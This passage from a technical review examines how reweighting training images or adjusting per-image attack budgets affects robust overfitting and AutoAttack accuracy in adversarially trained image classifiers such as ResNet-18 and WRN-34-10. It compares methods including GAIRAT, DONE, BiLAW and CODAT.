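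This is because the difference between the classes in easy data is large relative to the noise, so the largest-margin direction lies closer to $\eta$. But the theorem compares finished classifiers trained on different data, so it doesn't describe robust overfitting, which is a decline during one run. Adversarial training also reaches the same direction here as ordinary training, so the model can't explain why late training does much more harm when it includes attacks.

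For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how sharply the output can change if the network fits its training data closely. The bound rises with the difficulty of the data and the budget. To check it, they estimated an upper limit on the same quantity for their trained networks. This limit was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. The difference is in the predicted direction, although an upper limit can't confirm a lower bound.

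### Giving hard inputs less weight

Liu and colleagues then argue that the methods they examined for reducing robust overfitting all avoid fitting hard images. Instance-adaptive training gives each image its own attack budget, and hard images end up with small budgets. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces labels with the network's own predictions, and the network's classifications of hard images match these new targets much more often than the original labels.

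They also cite GAIRAT's failure under the logit-scaling attack as support, since GAIRAT gives hard images more weight. That inference is weak, because GAIRAT could have failed by giving easy images too little weight, even if the hard ones do no harm.

They test this more directly with their own weights, which are proportional to the true-class probability under attack and so reverse GAIRAT's order. Scaled to average 1, the weights are 1.65 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.75 for C. They added these weights to a fast training method that starts each attack from the perturbation found in the previous epoch. With a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.15%, compared with 44.48% for the original method. With partly softened labels, it was 51.17%.

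The 44.48% comes from RobustBench, not from their rerun, so other differences in training may contribute to the gain. They also fine-tuned a robust network on additional images for five epochs. This raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.01% to 55.49% with standard adversarial training and to 56.99% with their method. That method combines the weights with a KL term like the one in TRADES, so the gain isn't due to the weights alone. Neither comparison includes natural accuracy.

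### Inputs that the network fits late

A deletion experiment seems at first to support GAIRAT's explanation. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, removed CIFAR-10 images from training according to their adversarial loss. Removing small-loss images from the start of training prevented robust overfitting, but removing large-loss images just before overfitting normally begins did not.

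An image can have a small loss by the end of training and still count as hard, because Liu and colleagues rank images by their average loss over the whole run. Yu and colleagues found that most of the overfitting came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate fell at epoch 100. Images whose loss was already small before then contributed little.

The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, images that are easy from the start do little harm, and the damage occurs when the network fits images it had previously found harder. GAIRAT's jump in well-defended images at the first learning-rate cut probably also comes from the network fitting these harder images. If so, the newly well-defended images do contribute to robust overfitting, but mainly because the network fits them too closely, not because they draw training away from other images.

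Some disagreement remains about which images cause the overfitting. Substantial overfitting remained after the large-loss images were removed at epoch 100, which suggests that the very hardest images are not the main cause. The cause may instead be images of middling difficulty, which the network can fit once the learning rate falls.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, suggest why late fitting does harm. The usual training label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Adversarial training trains the network to produce that output for every allowed version of an image. For an image near the decision boundary, this target may be unreasonable even if the label is correct, and the network can reach it only by memorising the image.

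They point out that robust overfitting disappears at small perturbation budgets, where the demand is easier to meet. They also trained two networks with different random seeds and found that the same images tended to have high adversarial losses in both, with a Kendall correlation of 0.85. Both findings fit their explanation, but they could fit others too. For example, images could be consistently hard even if their labels were suitable.

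Their other experiments weaken GAIRAT's argument from limited capacity. Without explicit regularisation, a WRN-28-10 reached almost 100% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images. With TRADES, it did so even when every label was random. Networks of this size therefore have enough capacity to fit the adversarial examples, and the errors that remained after 100 epochs in GAIRAT's experiments were due more to how the networks were trained than to their capacity.

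### Preventing overfitting without gaining robustness

Yu and colleagues tested two ways to stop a network from fitting images with small losses. On CIFAR-10, they counted a loss as small if it was below 1.5, which means the network gives the true class a probability above 0.22. A and C therefore have small losses, and B has a large one.

*Loss scaling* multiplies every small loss until it equals 1.5. *Weight perturbation* briefly shifts the network's parameters in the direction that raises the small losses and computes the training update from there. The results are for a close variant of ResNet-18:

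| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Loss scaling almost eliminated robust overfitting, but the network was far less robust than the baseline under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues used loss scaling only to test the cause of overfitting, and they attribute the poor result to the same sensitivity to logit scaling that GAIRAT has.

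Loss scaling is also a form of instance reweighting, but it gives more weight to the inputs that GAIRAT gives less. A gets a weight of 2.5, C 1.1 and B 1. An image with a true-class probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 149 and has a stronger effect on the network than B does. Both methods do well against PGD and badly against AutoAttack. Extreme weights can apparently cause gradient masking whichever inputs they favour, so GAIRAT's failure is weak evidence about which inputs deserve more weight.

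Weight perturbation produced a real gain on both this network and WRN-34-10, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.13% to 54.65%. The main tables don't report natural accuracy. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained this way still gave the true class an average probability of only about 0.4 on the training data after 200 epochs. Adding the softened targets of Dong and colleagues, described below, did not improve robust accuracy further. The two methods may therefore both help by keeping the network from becoming too confident on its training data.

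### Why weights can lose their effect

In ordinary training, weights sometimes don't change what the network finally learns, though all of these arguments assume they do. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected how often the networks predicted each class early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the effect had disappeared for most of the weights they tried.

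Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its logits larger. For a confident correct prediction, the cross-entropy loss is roughly $e^{-sm}$, where $m$ is the input's margin and $s$ is the overall scale of the logits. A weight $\omega$ then has the same effect as a change in the margin:

$$\omega\, e^{-sm} = e^{-s\left(m - \frac{\ln \omega}{s}\right)}.$$

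A weight of 256 is equivalent to reducing the margin by 1.1 at $s$ = 5, but by only 0.06 at $s$ = 100. As the logits grow, the inputs with the smallest margins determine the boundary almost regardless of their weights.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a version of this for linear classifiers. If the classifier can separate the training data, the weights affect how quickly it approaches the largest-margin boundary but not which boundary it approaches. Larger weights on inputs near the boundary can speed this up, which is an argument for GAIRAT's choice of inputs when training time is short. If the classifier can't separate all the data, the weights help determine the final solution, but only through the part of the data it can't separate.

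Their result covers fixed weights, whereas GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR recompute the weights throughout training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to changing weights. In a linear model with more parameters than training inputs and a squared-error loss, every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one such combination, added to the starting parameters, fits all the labels exactly. The weights change the path to that solution, but any run that reaches zero training error ends there.

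Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, provided that every input's weight settles at a positive value. Regularisation can restore the weights' influence, but only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network) and a penalty on large parameters each restored some of that influence.

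Adversarial training usually differs from these settings in several ways. It often stops before the network fits all its adversarial examples, and it normally includes a penalty on large parameters. The adversarial examples also change as the network changes, while the theorems assume fixed training inputs. GAIRAT's smallest weights are so close to zero that a guarantee about the eventual result of training would be little help in predicting the result of a run of ordinary length.

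GAIRAT's weights still mattered at the end of training. On WRN-32-10, its lead over standard adversarial training under PGD-20 was larger for the last network than for the best one. The lead might well have shrunk if the networks had trained until they fitted all their training data, as Dong and colleagues' networks did.

The linear theory also suggests a problem for methods that give fragile inputs more weight. It predicts that weights have a lasting effect mainly through the inputs the classifier can't fit. In adversarial training, many of these inputs are probably ambiguous, mislabelled or too close to the boundary for any network to defend at the full budget, so the weights would have the most influence on inputs with the least reliable labels.

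### Different attack budgets for different inputs

Instead of changing an input's weight, a training method can change how strongly it attacks the input. In their 2024 paper, Fakorede and colleagues reduce the budget for inputs that the network misclassifies and increase it for those that it classifies confidently:

$$\varepsilon_i = e^{\alpha\, \text{PM-nat}_i} \cdot \frac{8}{255},$$

where PM-nat is the probability margin on the natural input and α is 0.58 for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Inputs A and B get a budget of 12.9/255 and C gets 7.5/255. B therefore faces a stronger attack during training, although it already fails at 8/255, because its natural output is the same as A's.

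Another version replaces the margin with $d_{\text{std}}$, the spread of the class probabilities around the true class's probability. This measure is never negative, so no input gets a budget below 8/255. A and B each get 12.3/255, and C gets 9.0/255.

On CIFAR-10, both versions improved robustness with either base loss:

| Network | Method | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 84.10% | 47.95% |
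| ResNet-18 | + margin-based budgets | 83.78% | 49.96% |
| ResNet-18 | + spread-based budgets | 83.56% | 50.01% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.65% | 48.96% |
| ResNet-18 | + margin-based budgets | 82.89% | 50.73% |
| ResNet-18 | + spread-based budgets | 82.69% | 50.19% |
| WRN-34-10 | Standard adversarial training | 86.21% | 51.92% |
| WRN-34-10 | + margin-based budgets | 86.82% | 54.16% |
| WRN-34-10 | + spread-based budgets | 86.09% | 54.08% |
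| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.70% | 53.06% |
| WRN-34-10 | + margin-based budgets | 86.09% | 54.38% |
| WRN-34-10 | + spread-based budgets | 85.62% | 54.49% |

With standard adversarial training, margin-based budgets raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL-AT lowered it and VIR-AT raised it very little. Natural accuracy barely changed. The gains extend to other datasets. On SVHN, margin-based budgets raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.94% to 49.73% and lowered natural accuracy by 0.8 points. On TinyImageNet, they raised both, by 1.8 and 2.4 points.

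The improvement more likely comes from stronger attacks on inputs that the network already handles well than from smaller budgets for fragile inputs. The spread-based version never lowers the budget below 8/255, yet with standard adversarial training it did about as well as the version that does. Earlier methods that focused on fitting the budget to each input fared worse. In the same paper's comparison, MMA reached only 44.52% under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10, and according to the paper, instance-adaptive training had lower reported accuracy under PGD than standard adversarial training.

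The method's results could also come from stronger attacks in general. It trains for 80 epochs with an attack budget of 4/255, then raises the average budget above 8/255 for the last 30. The main comparisons don't include a network trained on the same schedule with a single enlarged budget shared by all images. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the results depends on matching the budget to the input.

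RobustLT, the method in *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also adjusts budgets, but to correct for unbalanced data. When a few classes supply most of the images, networks become overconfident about those classes. RobustLT gives larger budgets to rare classes and smaller ones to common classes. A larger budget pushes the decision boundary farther from a rare class's inputs.

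This doesn't necessarily contradict Fakorede and colleagues, even though rare classes are usually less robust. RobustLT corrects for a lack of examples, and an image in a rare class may not be ambiguous or close to the boundary for any other reason. It also sets budgets by class, so two images in the same class get the same budget however fragile they are.

### Softened labels

If the problem is an unreasonable label, another remedy is to change the label and leave the attack alone. Dong and colleagues keep a running average $p_i$ of the network's past predictions for each training image and add a penalty for departing from it:

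$$L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i) + w\,\|f_\theta(x_i') - \hat p_i\|_2^2, \qquad p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i),$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1. They increase $w$ gradually to 30. The label still favours full confidence, but an image about which the network has long been unsure has a target that pulls the other way. The technique is called *temporal ensembling*.

They compared it with several alternatives using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Label smoothing* moves a fixed share of every label to the other classes. *Distillation* trains the network partly on the outputs of other networks, and the version tested here also averages the network's parameters over training. *Co-teaching* trains two networks at once, and each filters the other's training images, removing those whose labels look unsuitable.

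| Method | Natural, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.75% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Label smoothing | 82.68% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Distillation with parameter averaging | 84.84% | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| Co-teaching | 81.94% | 49.60% | 48.49% |

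Label smoothing, which softens every label equally, left most of the overfitting in place. The three methods whose targets depend on the image gained 2.5 to 2.9 points over the baseline's best network and lost at most one point afterwards. This suggests that softening some labels more than others helps, although stronger smoothing might have narrowed the difference.

Co-teaching, which leaves out suspect images, shows the reverse of GAIRAT's pattern. Its accuracy was 1.4 points lower than the baseline's under PGD-10 but 1.9 points higher under AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues conclude that discarding images works less well than softening their labels because it leaves less training data.

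Temporal ensembling also helps on datasets other than CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 46.61% to 51.44% and natural accuracy from 89.00% to 90.09%. Added to TRADES on CIFAR-100, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.61% to 25.27% and natural accuracy from 57.98% to 59.35%.

More recent work has changed the targets in other ways. The 2026 method of Luo and colleagues, described in the previous section, corrects the target for each image, which worked better than using class averages. In 2025, Amerehi and Healy added classes for the transformation applied to an image and moved 3% of each label to them. This change is the same size for every image, regardless of how fragile the image is.

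On ImageNet, the extra classes raised a ResNet-50's natural accuracy from 67.8% to 73.3% and its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 29.7% to 67.3%. With the extra classes, an attack with a budget of nearly 8/255 therefore lowered accuracy by only six points. Such a large gain from a small change in the labels is a reason to suspect gradient masking, and Amerehi and Healy did not run AutoAttack.

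### Stronger penalties for unstable predictions

MART and ARoW seem to do the opposite, since both weight the KL term to regularise fragile inputs more. MART multiplies this term by one minus the true-class probability on the natural input, which gives A and B a weight of 0.10 each and C a weight of 0.60. ARoW uses the probability under attack instead, so B gets the largest weight.

In the experiments of Fakorede and colleagues, MART did slightly worse than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack and lost natural accuracy:

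| Network | Method | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 84.10% | 52.72% | 47.95% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 80.32% | 55.15% | 47.63% |
| ResNet-18 | MART + margin-based budgets | 82.23% | 57.10% | 49.53% |
| WRN-34-10 | Standard adversarial training | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| WRN-34-10 | MART | 84.17% | 58.10% | 51.11% |
| WRN-34-10 | MART + margin-based budgets | 85.70% | 60.65% | 53.80% |

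In experiments by its developers, Yang and colleagues, ARoW beat TRADES by 1.7 points under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, with almost the same natural accuracy.

The choice of score may explain part of the difference. MART's weight can't distinguish B from A, so it gives no extra weight to an input that the network classifies confidently until the attack. The two methods also use labels differently. MART applies its classification loss to the adversarial examples, which pushes the network toward full confidence on the attacked versions of fragile images. ARoW, like TRADES, applies the label only to the natural image and trains the network to produce a matching output on the attacked version.

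This makes ARoW more compatible with the memorisation account than it first appears. For C, the natural output is (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), and the KL term penalises only the changes an attack makes to this uncertain prediction. Liu and colleagues similarly argue for their fine-tuning method that a network often misclassifies both the natural and attacked versions of a hard image, so its natural output is an easier target than the label. Increasing the KL weight on such an image encourages a stable prediction without also pushing the network to memorise a doubtful label on every attacked version.

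The same distinction may help explain why MAIL and VIR did better with TRADES than with standard adversarial training. Their weights make training put more emphasis on keeping outputs stable for fragile inputs when used with TRADES, but on fitting the labels of those inputs under attack when used with standard adversarial training. The evidence is indirect, however, because the TRADES versions may also have gained from a stronger penalty overall.

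For fragile inputs, a direct test would lower the weight of the label and raise the weight of the KL term, and compare that with making each change alone. The fine-tuning experiment of Liu and colleagues doesn't do this, because it reduces both terms together for hard images.

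## Weights that protect the weakest inputs, and their cost to the average

GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR compute their weights from hand-designed formulas. Other methods derive the weights from a goal, which is often to protect whatever does worst under attack. Such a method can achieve its goal and still lower average robustness. Some methods that treat whole classes differently have clearly improved the weakest class's robustness under AutoAttack, though average robustness usually fell somewhat. No comparable evidence exists yet for the weakest individual inputs.

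### Deriving weights from the worst case

Sow and colleagues call their method DONE, from "doubly robust instance reweighted". For the current network, it finds the weights that make the total adversarial loss as large as possible, then trains the network to lower that loss. With no restriction, all the weight would go to the single input with the highest loss. DONE therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from equal weights:

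$$\max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i L_i - r \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log(n w_i) \qquad \text{with } w_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Here $L_i$ is the adversarial loss of input $i$, and the second sum is the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights. The constant $r$ sets the price of inequality. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one input to another can't raise the total, so the derivative $L_i - r\log(n w_i) - r$ must be the same for every input. Solving for $w_i$ gives

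$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/r}}.$$

Because the loss is cross-entropy, the weight at $r$ = 1 is inversely proportional to the true-class probability under attack. For the three example inputs, the weights are:

| $r$ | A (kept under attack) | B (lost under attack) | C (already wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards infinity | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
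| 0.1 | 0.00004 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A very large $r$ turns DONE into standard adversarial training, and an $r$ near 0 leaves only the worst input. Putting the weights back into the objective gives a single loss,

$$r \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/r}\right),$$

which lies between the average loss and the largest one. For A, B and C, the average is 1.20, the largest is 1.61, and this loss is 1.28 at $r$ = 1. Its gradient is exactly the weighted sum of the inputs' gradients, so the weighted updates lower a definite quantity. GAIRAT's weights have no such loss behind them. Sow and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions, that their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient of the training loss vanishes. The proof doesn't cover test images or other attacks.

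In the experiments, $r$ starts at 10 and falls to 1 at epoch 40 and to 0.1 at epoch 50 of 60. The early weights are nearly equal because the losses are less informative then. By the end, B's weight is about 25,000 times A's.

Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, warn that exact weights of this kind may overfit to outliers. The risk is greatest when $r$ is small. A mislabelled image with a true-class probability of 0.02 under attack would count ten times as much as B at $r$ = 1, but ten billion times as much at $r$ = 0.1, enough to outweigh the rest of its batch. The heavily weighted images that Sow and colleagues show are often ambiguous. One, labelled as a deer, also has a car in the background.

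Feoktistov and colleagues propose an alternative, ALSO, which moves the weights gradually towards the worst case. Without attacks, it had a better average score than ordinary training on all 14 tabular datasets, though often by very little. RECOVER, which uses the exact weights, did better than ordinary training on only one. The weights may not explain the difference, because RECOVER lacks ALSO's adaptive step sizes. The one experiment with adversarial attacks gives weights to types of attack instead of inputs, so it doesn't show whether changing the weights gradually would improve DONE.

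### What DONE gains

Sow and colleagues tested three versions of DONE that differ in how they compute the training attack. DONE-GD takes plain gradient steps, DONE-PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and DONE-ADAM uses the Adam optimiser. The CIFAR-10 results include accuracy on the weakest 30% of classes, which is three of the ten:

| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | PGD-20, weakest classes | AutoAttack |
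|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.10% | 49.29% | 28.35% | 45.22% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 37.45% | 41.10% |
| MAIL | 83.47% | 55.12% | 37.30% | 44.08% |
| DONE-GD | 82.91% | 57.65% | 40.13% | 45.58% |
| DONE-PGD | 81.68% | 58.71% | 40.27% | 44.41% |
| DONE-ADAM | 82.25% | 58.51% | 40.36% | 44.20% |

DONE-GD raised accuracy on the weakest classes by almost 12 points under PGD and barely changed overall accuracy under AutoAttack. The other two versions, which differ from it only in the attack, lost about a point under AutoAttack. That difference is larger than DONE-GD's gain of 0.36 points over the baseline, so the gain can't be credited to the weights.

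It is unclear how much of the 12-point gain is real, because Sow and colleagues tested the weakest classes only with PGD. GAIRAT gained nine points on its weakest classes under PGD but lost four points overall under AutoAttack. DONE-GD's overall accuracy was 12 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, compared with four points for the baseline, so PGD overstates DONE's robustness too.

The gain also isn't especially concentrated in the weak classes. Sow and colleagues attribute most of DONE's improvement over MAIL to these classes, but according to the figures in the table, the weak classes account for about a third of DONE-GD's improvement, close to their share of the images.

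DONE-GD maintained its AutoAttack accuracy, which is a little surprising because by the end of training it gives inputs like A almost as little weight as GAIRAT does. This may be because the steep weights apply only in the last ten epochs, when the learning rate is probably low, or because the attack is different.

On other datasets, the AutoAttack results were better or about the same. DONE-ADAM gained 2.9 points on SVHN (from 46.27% to 49.13%) and 2.0 on STL-10, and lost less than a point of natural accuracy on each. On the GTSRB traffic signs, it was about level with the baseline (57.70% against 57.83%). When Sow and colleagues removed images from some CIFAR-10 classes to unbalance the data, DONE-GD gained half a point under AutoAttack and 4.5 points of natural accuracy. Its accuracy on the weakest classes under PGD rose from 6.25% to 17.19%.

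### An attacker who picks easy targets

In *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) justify unequal weights by imagining an attacker who chooses which images to attack. Their method, weighted margin-aware minimax risk (WMMR), weights each input by $e^{-\alpha\,\text{PM-adv}}$, where PM-adv is the probability margin under attack. The formula is fixed and they set α by hand, although they call the weights learnable. At α = 2, B gets about four times the weight of A.

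They also use this formula for testing. Instead of counting all images equally, they assume the attacker selects each image with probability proportional to its weight. Of the three example inputs, only A survives the attack, so ordinary robust accuracy is 33%. Against an attacker who selects with α = 1, it is 21%. Unlike most tests in this section, this one measures weak individual inputs.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues compared TRADES with and without their weights (α = 2 in training, 1 in testing):

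| Attack | Selection of images | TRADES | TRADES + WMMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 on cross-entropy | Equal | 53.38% | 54.10% |
| PGD-20 on cross-entropy | Favours weak images | 33.36% | 36.36% |
| PGD-20 on a margin loss | Equal | 49.50% | 48.95% |
| PGD-20 on a margin loss | Favours weak images | 25.64% | 25.70% |

The three-point gain on weak images nearly disappears when PGD uses a different loss function, and the small average gain becomes a small drop. Milder weights (α = 0.1) still give gains of 0.8 points on average and 0.5 points on weak images under the margin attack.

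Another weakness of the measure is that it depends on how confident the network is. Halving all the margins of the plain TRADES network would not change any predictions, but an attacker with α = 2 would then select images exactly as one with α = 1 does now, and measured accuracy would rise from 19.78% to 33.36%. Training with margin-based weights could raise the score in this way without making any more images robust.

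Zeng and colleagues claim no significant drop in average robustness, but they tested with PGD and not AutoAttack. Sow and colleagues ran AutoAttack and measured 40.90% robust accuracy for WMMR, more than four points below standard adversarial training.

### Weights learned from held-out images

In *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022) use a second, very small network to set the weight of each training example. Its inputs are the differences between the true-class probability and the probability of each other class. They include every class because the runner-up on the natural image is often not the class that the classifier predicts under attack, especially in robust networks.

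Their method, BiLAW, sets aside 1,000 training images as a validation set and repeats three steps:

1. Make a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. Measure the adversarial loss of the updated classifier on validation images, and adjust the weighting network to lower it.
3. Return to the classifier as it was before the trial, and update it with the new weights.

In effect, an image gains weight if training on it also reduces the loss on the validation images. BiLAW therefore optimizes for the average, whereas DONE searches for the weights that maximize the training loss. As Holtz and colleagues define it, the weighting network takes only the output on the natural image as input, so A and B get the same weight.

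On CIFAR-10 with WRN-32-10, the results were:

| Method | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.9% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| WMMR | 80.6% | 49.5% | 40.6% |
| Weights set directly for each image | 86.6% | 52.8% | 42.9% |
| BiLAW | 87.4% | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 83.1% | 53.9% | 52.1% |
| BiLAW-TRADES | 87.1% | 57.4% | 53.6% |

Under AutoAttack, BiLAW gained 3.4 points over standard adversarial training, and BiLAW-TRADES gained 1.5 over TRADES. Natural accuracy rose in both cases. This is better than most reweighting methods achieve, but it is uncertain because the AutoAttack figures come from only 1,000 test images, so the 1.5-point gain amounts to 15 images. On CIFAR-100, BiLAW-TRADES raised natural accuracy from 56.5% to 62.8% and AutoAttack accuracy from 26.9% to 27.2%.

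The third row of the table shows that learning from validation images isn't enough by itself. When each image's weight depended directly on how well its gradient agreed with the validation gradient, AutoAttack accuracy fell by five points. Restricting the weights to a function of the network's output may make them less noisy and less likely to fit the particular attack used for validation.

Holtz and colleagues found that cats, birds and other animals tended to get larger weights than ships and cars, and that many of the most heavily weighted images were hard for people to identify. They did not report whether the weakest classes or images became more robust.

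### Protecting the weakest class

Research on *robust fairness* tries to even out robustness between classes, and it usually tests the weakest class under AutoAttack. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, derive class weights much as DONE derives input weights. Their method, CODAT, limits how far the weights can depart from equality by a different measure, the chi-square divergence. With $K$ classes, the weight of class $k$ is

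$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k - \bar R}{s}\right),$$

where $R_k$ is the average adversarial loss of the class, $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation across classes, and η sets the limit. Training then minimises $\bar R + \sqrt{\eta}\,s$, the average loss plus a penalty on the spread between classes.

These weights grow in proportion to the loss, so they are much milder than DONE's final ones. Three classes with the losses of A, B and C would get weights of 0.08, 0.51 and 0.41 at η = 0.3, the setting for ResNet-18. But the formula can also give a class a negative weight, and training then pushes that class's loss up. At η = 0.8, the setting for WRN-34-10, this happens to any class whose loss is more than 1.1 standard deviations below the mean. The derivation rules out negative weights, but the published algorithm has no step to prevent them.

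Zhi and colleagues compared CODAT with several earlier methods, including worst-class adversarial training (WAT), which repeatedly shifts weight towards the classes doing worst. Each cell gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, then accuracy on the weakest class:

| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | WAT | CODAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.01%, 18.80% | 49.52%, 24.50% | 46.80%, 30.90% | 46.57%, 32.30% |
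| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 47.51%, 22.30% | 52.19%, 27.70% | 50.10%, 30.30% | 50.16%, 33.40% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 47.27%, 31.93% | 50.52%, 29.46% | 47.02%, 33.25% | 46.27%, 38.55% |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 33.88%, 5.75% | 34.68%, 9.00% | 29.66%, 11.63% | 29.54%, 13.25% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CODAT raised the weakest class's robust accuracy by 13.5 points and lowered average robust accuracy by only 0.4. Natural accuracy fell by about three points. Unlike DONE's gains for the weakest class, CODAT's hold under AutoAttack.

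CODAT's effect on the average depends on the baseline. Compared with TRADES, which already helps the weakest class on CIFAR-10, CODAT scored three points lower on average and 7.8 points higher on the weakest class. On WRN-34-10, its average was two points lower than that of TRADES. CODAT seems to improve both measures there relative to standard adversarial training, but that baseline is about four points below the one Fakorede and colleagues trained with the same architecture.

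Raising η protects the weakest class only up to a point. Zhi and colleagues trained networks with 20 values of η from 0.1 to 2. As η increased, average accuracy under PGD and CW fell steadily, while accuracy on the weakest class first rose and then fell.

In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the training targets instead of the weights. Their method, ABSLD, trains a small network to match the outputs of a larger robust one, sharpening those targets for classes with a high loss and softening them for the others. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its AutoAttack accuracy was 50.25% on average and 31.00% on the weakest class, compared with 46.44% and 16.80% for standard adversarial training.

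Most of the average gain comes from copying the larger network. RSLAD, the method ABSLD builds on, reached 51.25% on average and 25.50% on the weakest class without class-specific targets. Adding those targets therefore lowered the average by one point and raised the weakest class by 5.5, a trade-off similar to CODAT's.

Shah and colleagues list another approach, from 2025, that reduces the spectral norm (a measure of a matrix's overall size) of the table showing how often a network under attack mistakes one class for another.

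### What counts as no harm to the average

The standard for average accuracy differs across these papers. Sow and colleagues use a demanding one, AutoAttack accuracy competitive with standard adversarial training, and only one of their three versions meets it on CIFAR-10. Zeng and colleagues require only that average accuracy under PGD doesn't drop much. BiLAW's standard is the strictest, since its weights are meant to improve the average.

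Zhi and colleagues accept a lower average if the weakest class gains enough. They measure this trade-off with a *fairness elasticity coefficient*, $e^{g-d}$, where $g$ is the relative gain in the weakest class and $d$ is the relative fall in the average. A value above 1 counts as a success. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CODAT has a relative gain of 72% and a relative fall of 0.9%, which gives a coefficient of 2.03.

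When accuracy starts low, even a small improvement is a large relative gain. On STL-10, the weakest class's accuracy rose from 5.75% to 13.25%, a relative gain of 130%. CODAT got its highest coefficient, 3.24, on this dataset, although average accuracy fell by 4.3 points. If the same class was weakest in both networks, it gained 7.5 points while the other nine lost an average of nearly six points each.

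Zhao and colleagues divide the standard deviation across classes by the average, so a lower value can mean either more equal classes or a higher average. They also select the saved version of each network that has the highest mean of average and worst-class robustness. This gives the worst class as much influence as the whole test set, so the average accuracies they report may be lower than the same methods could reach.

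### From weak classes to weak inputs

A class weight is the same for every image in the class. In the robust network of Xu and colleagues, 17% of cat images withstood the attack and 34% of car images did not. Giving cats more weight therefore puts some of it on images that are already robust, and the fragile car images get less weight because most other car images are robust.

Robust accuracy on cats can also rise even if the most fragile cat images don't improve. An image counts as robust once its attack distance exceeds 8/255, so a method can raise accuracy by helping images just short of that limit, while those very close to the decision boundary stay where they are or get worse. Even with CODAT, two thirds of the images in the weakest CIFAR-10 class still fail under AutoAttack.

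The difference between weighting classes and weighting single images is smaller when there are many classes. CODAT computes its class losses separately for each batch of 128 images, and on CIFAR-100 a batch contains an average of 1.3 images per class, so its class weights are close to weights on single images. The CIFAR-100 results are weak evidence on whether this helps, because accuracy on the weakest class under AutoAttack rose from 1% to 2%, a difference of one test image.

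Weak inputs are harder to measure directly than weak classes. Accuracy on the weakest 30% of inputs would be zero for every network in this section, because each fails on more than 30% of its test images. The average attack distance of the weakest 30% would still differ between networks.

Another option is to choose a fixed group of fragile images in advance and compare AutoAttack accuracy on it. Researchers shouldn't use the baseline network from the comparison to choose the group. If the group consisted of images that the baseline misclassified under attack, the baseline would score zero, and a second run of the same method with another seed would probably score higher. They could instead use several separately trained networks to select the images, then test every method on them, including a rerun of the baseline.
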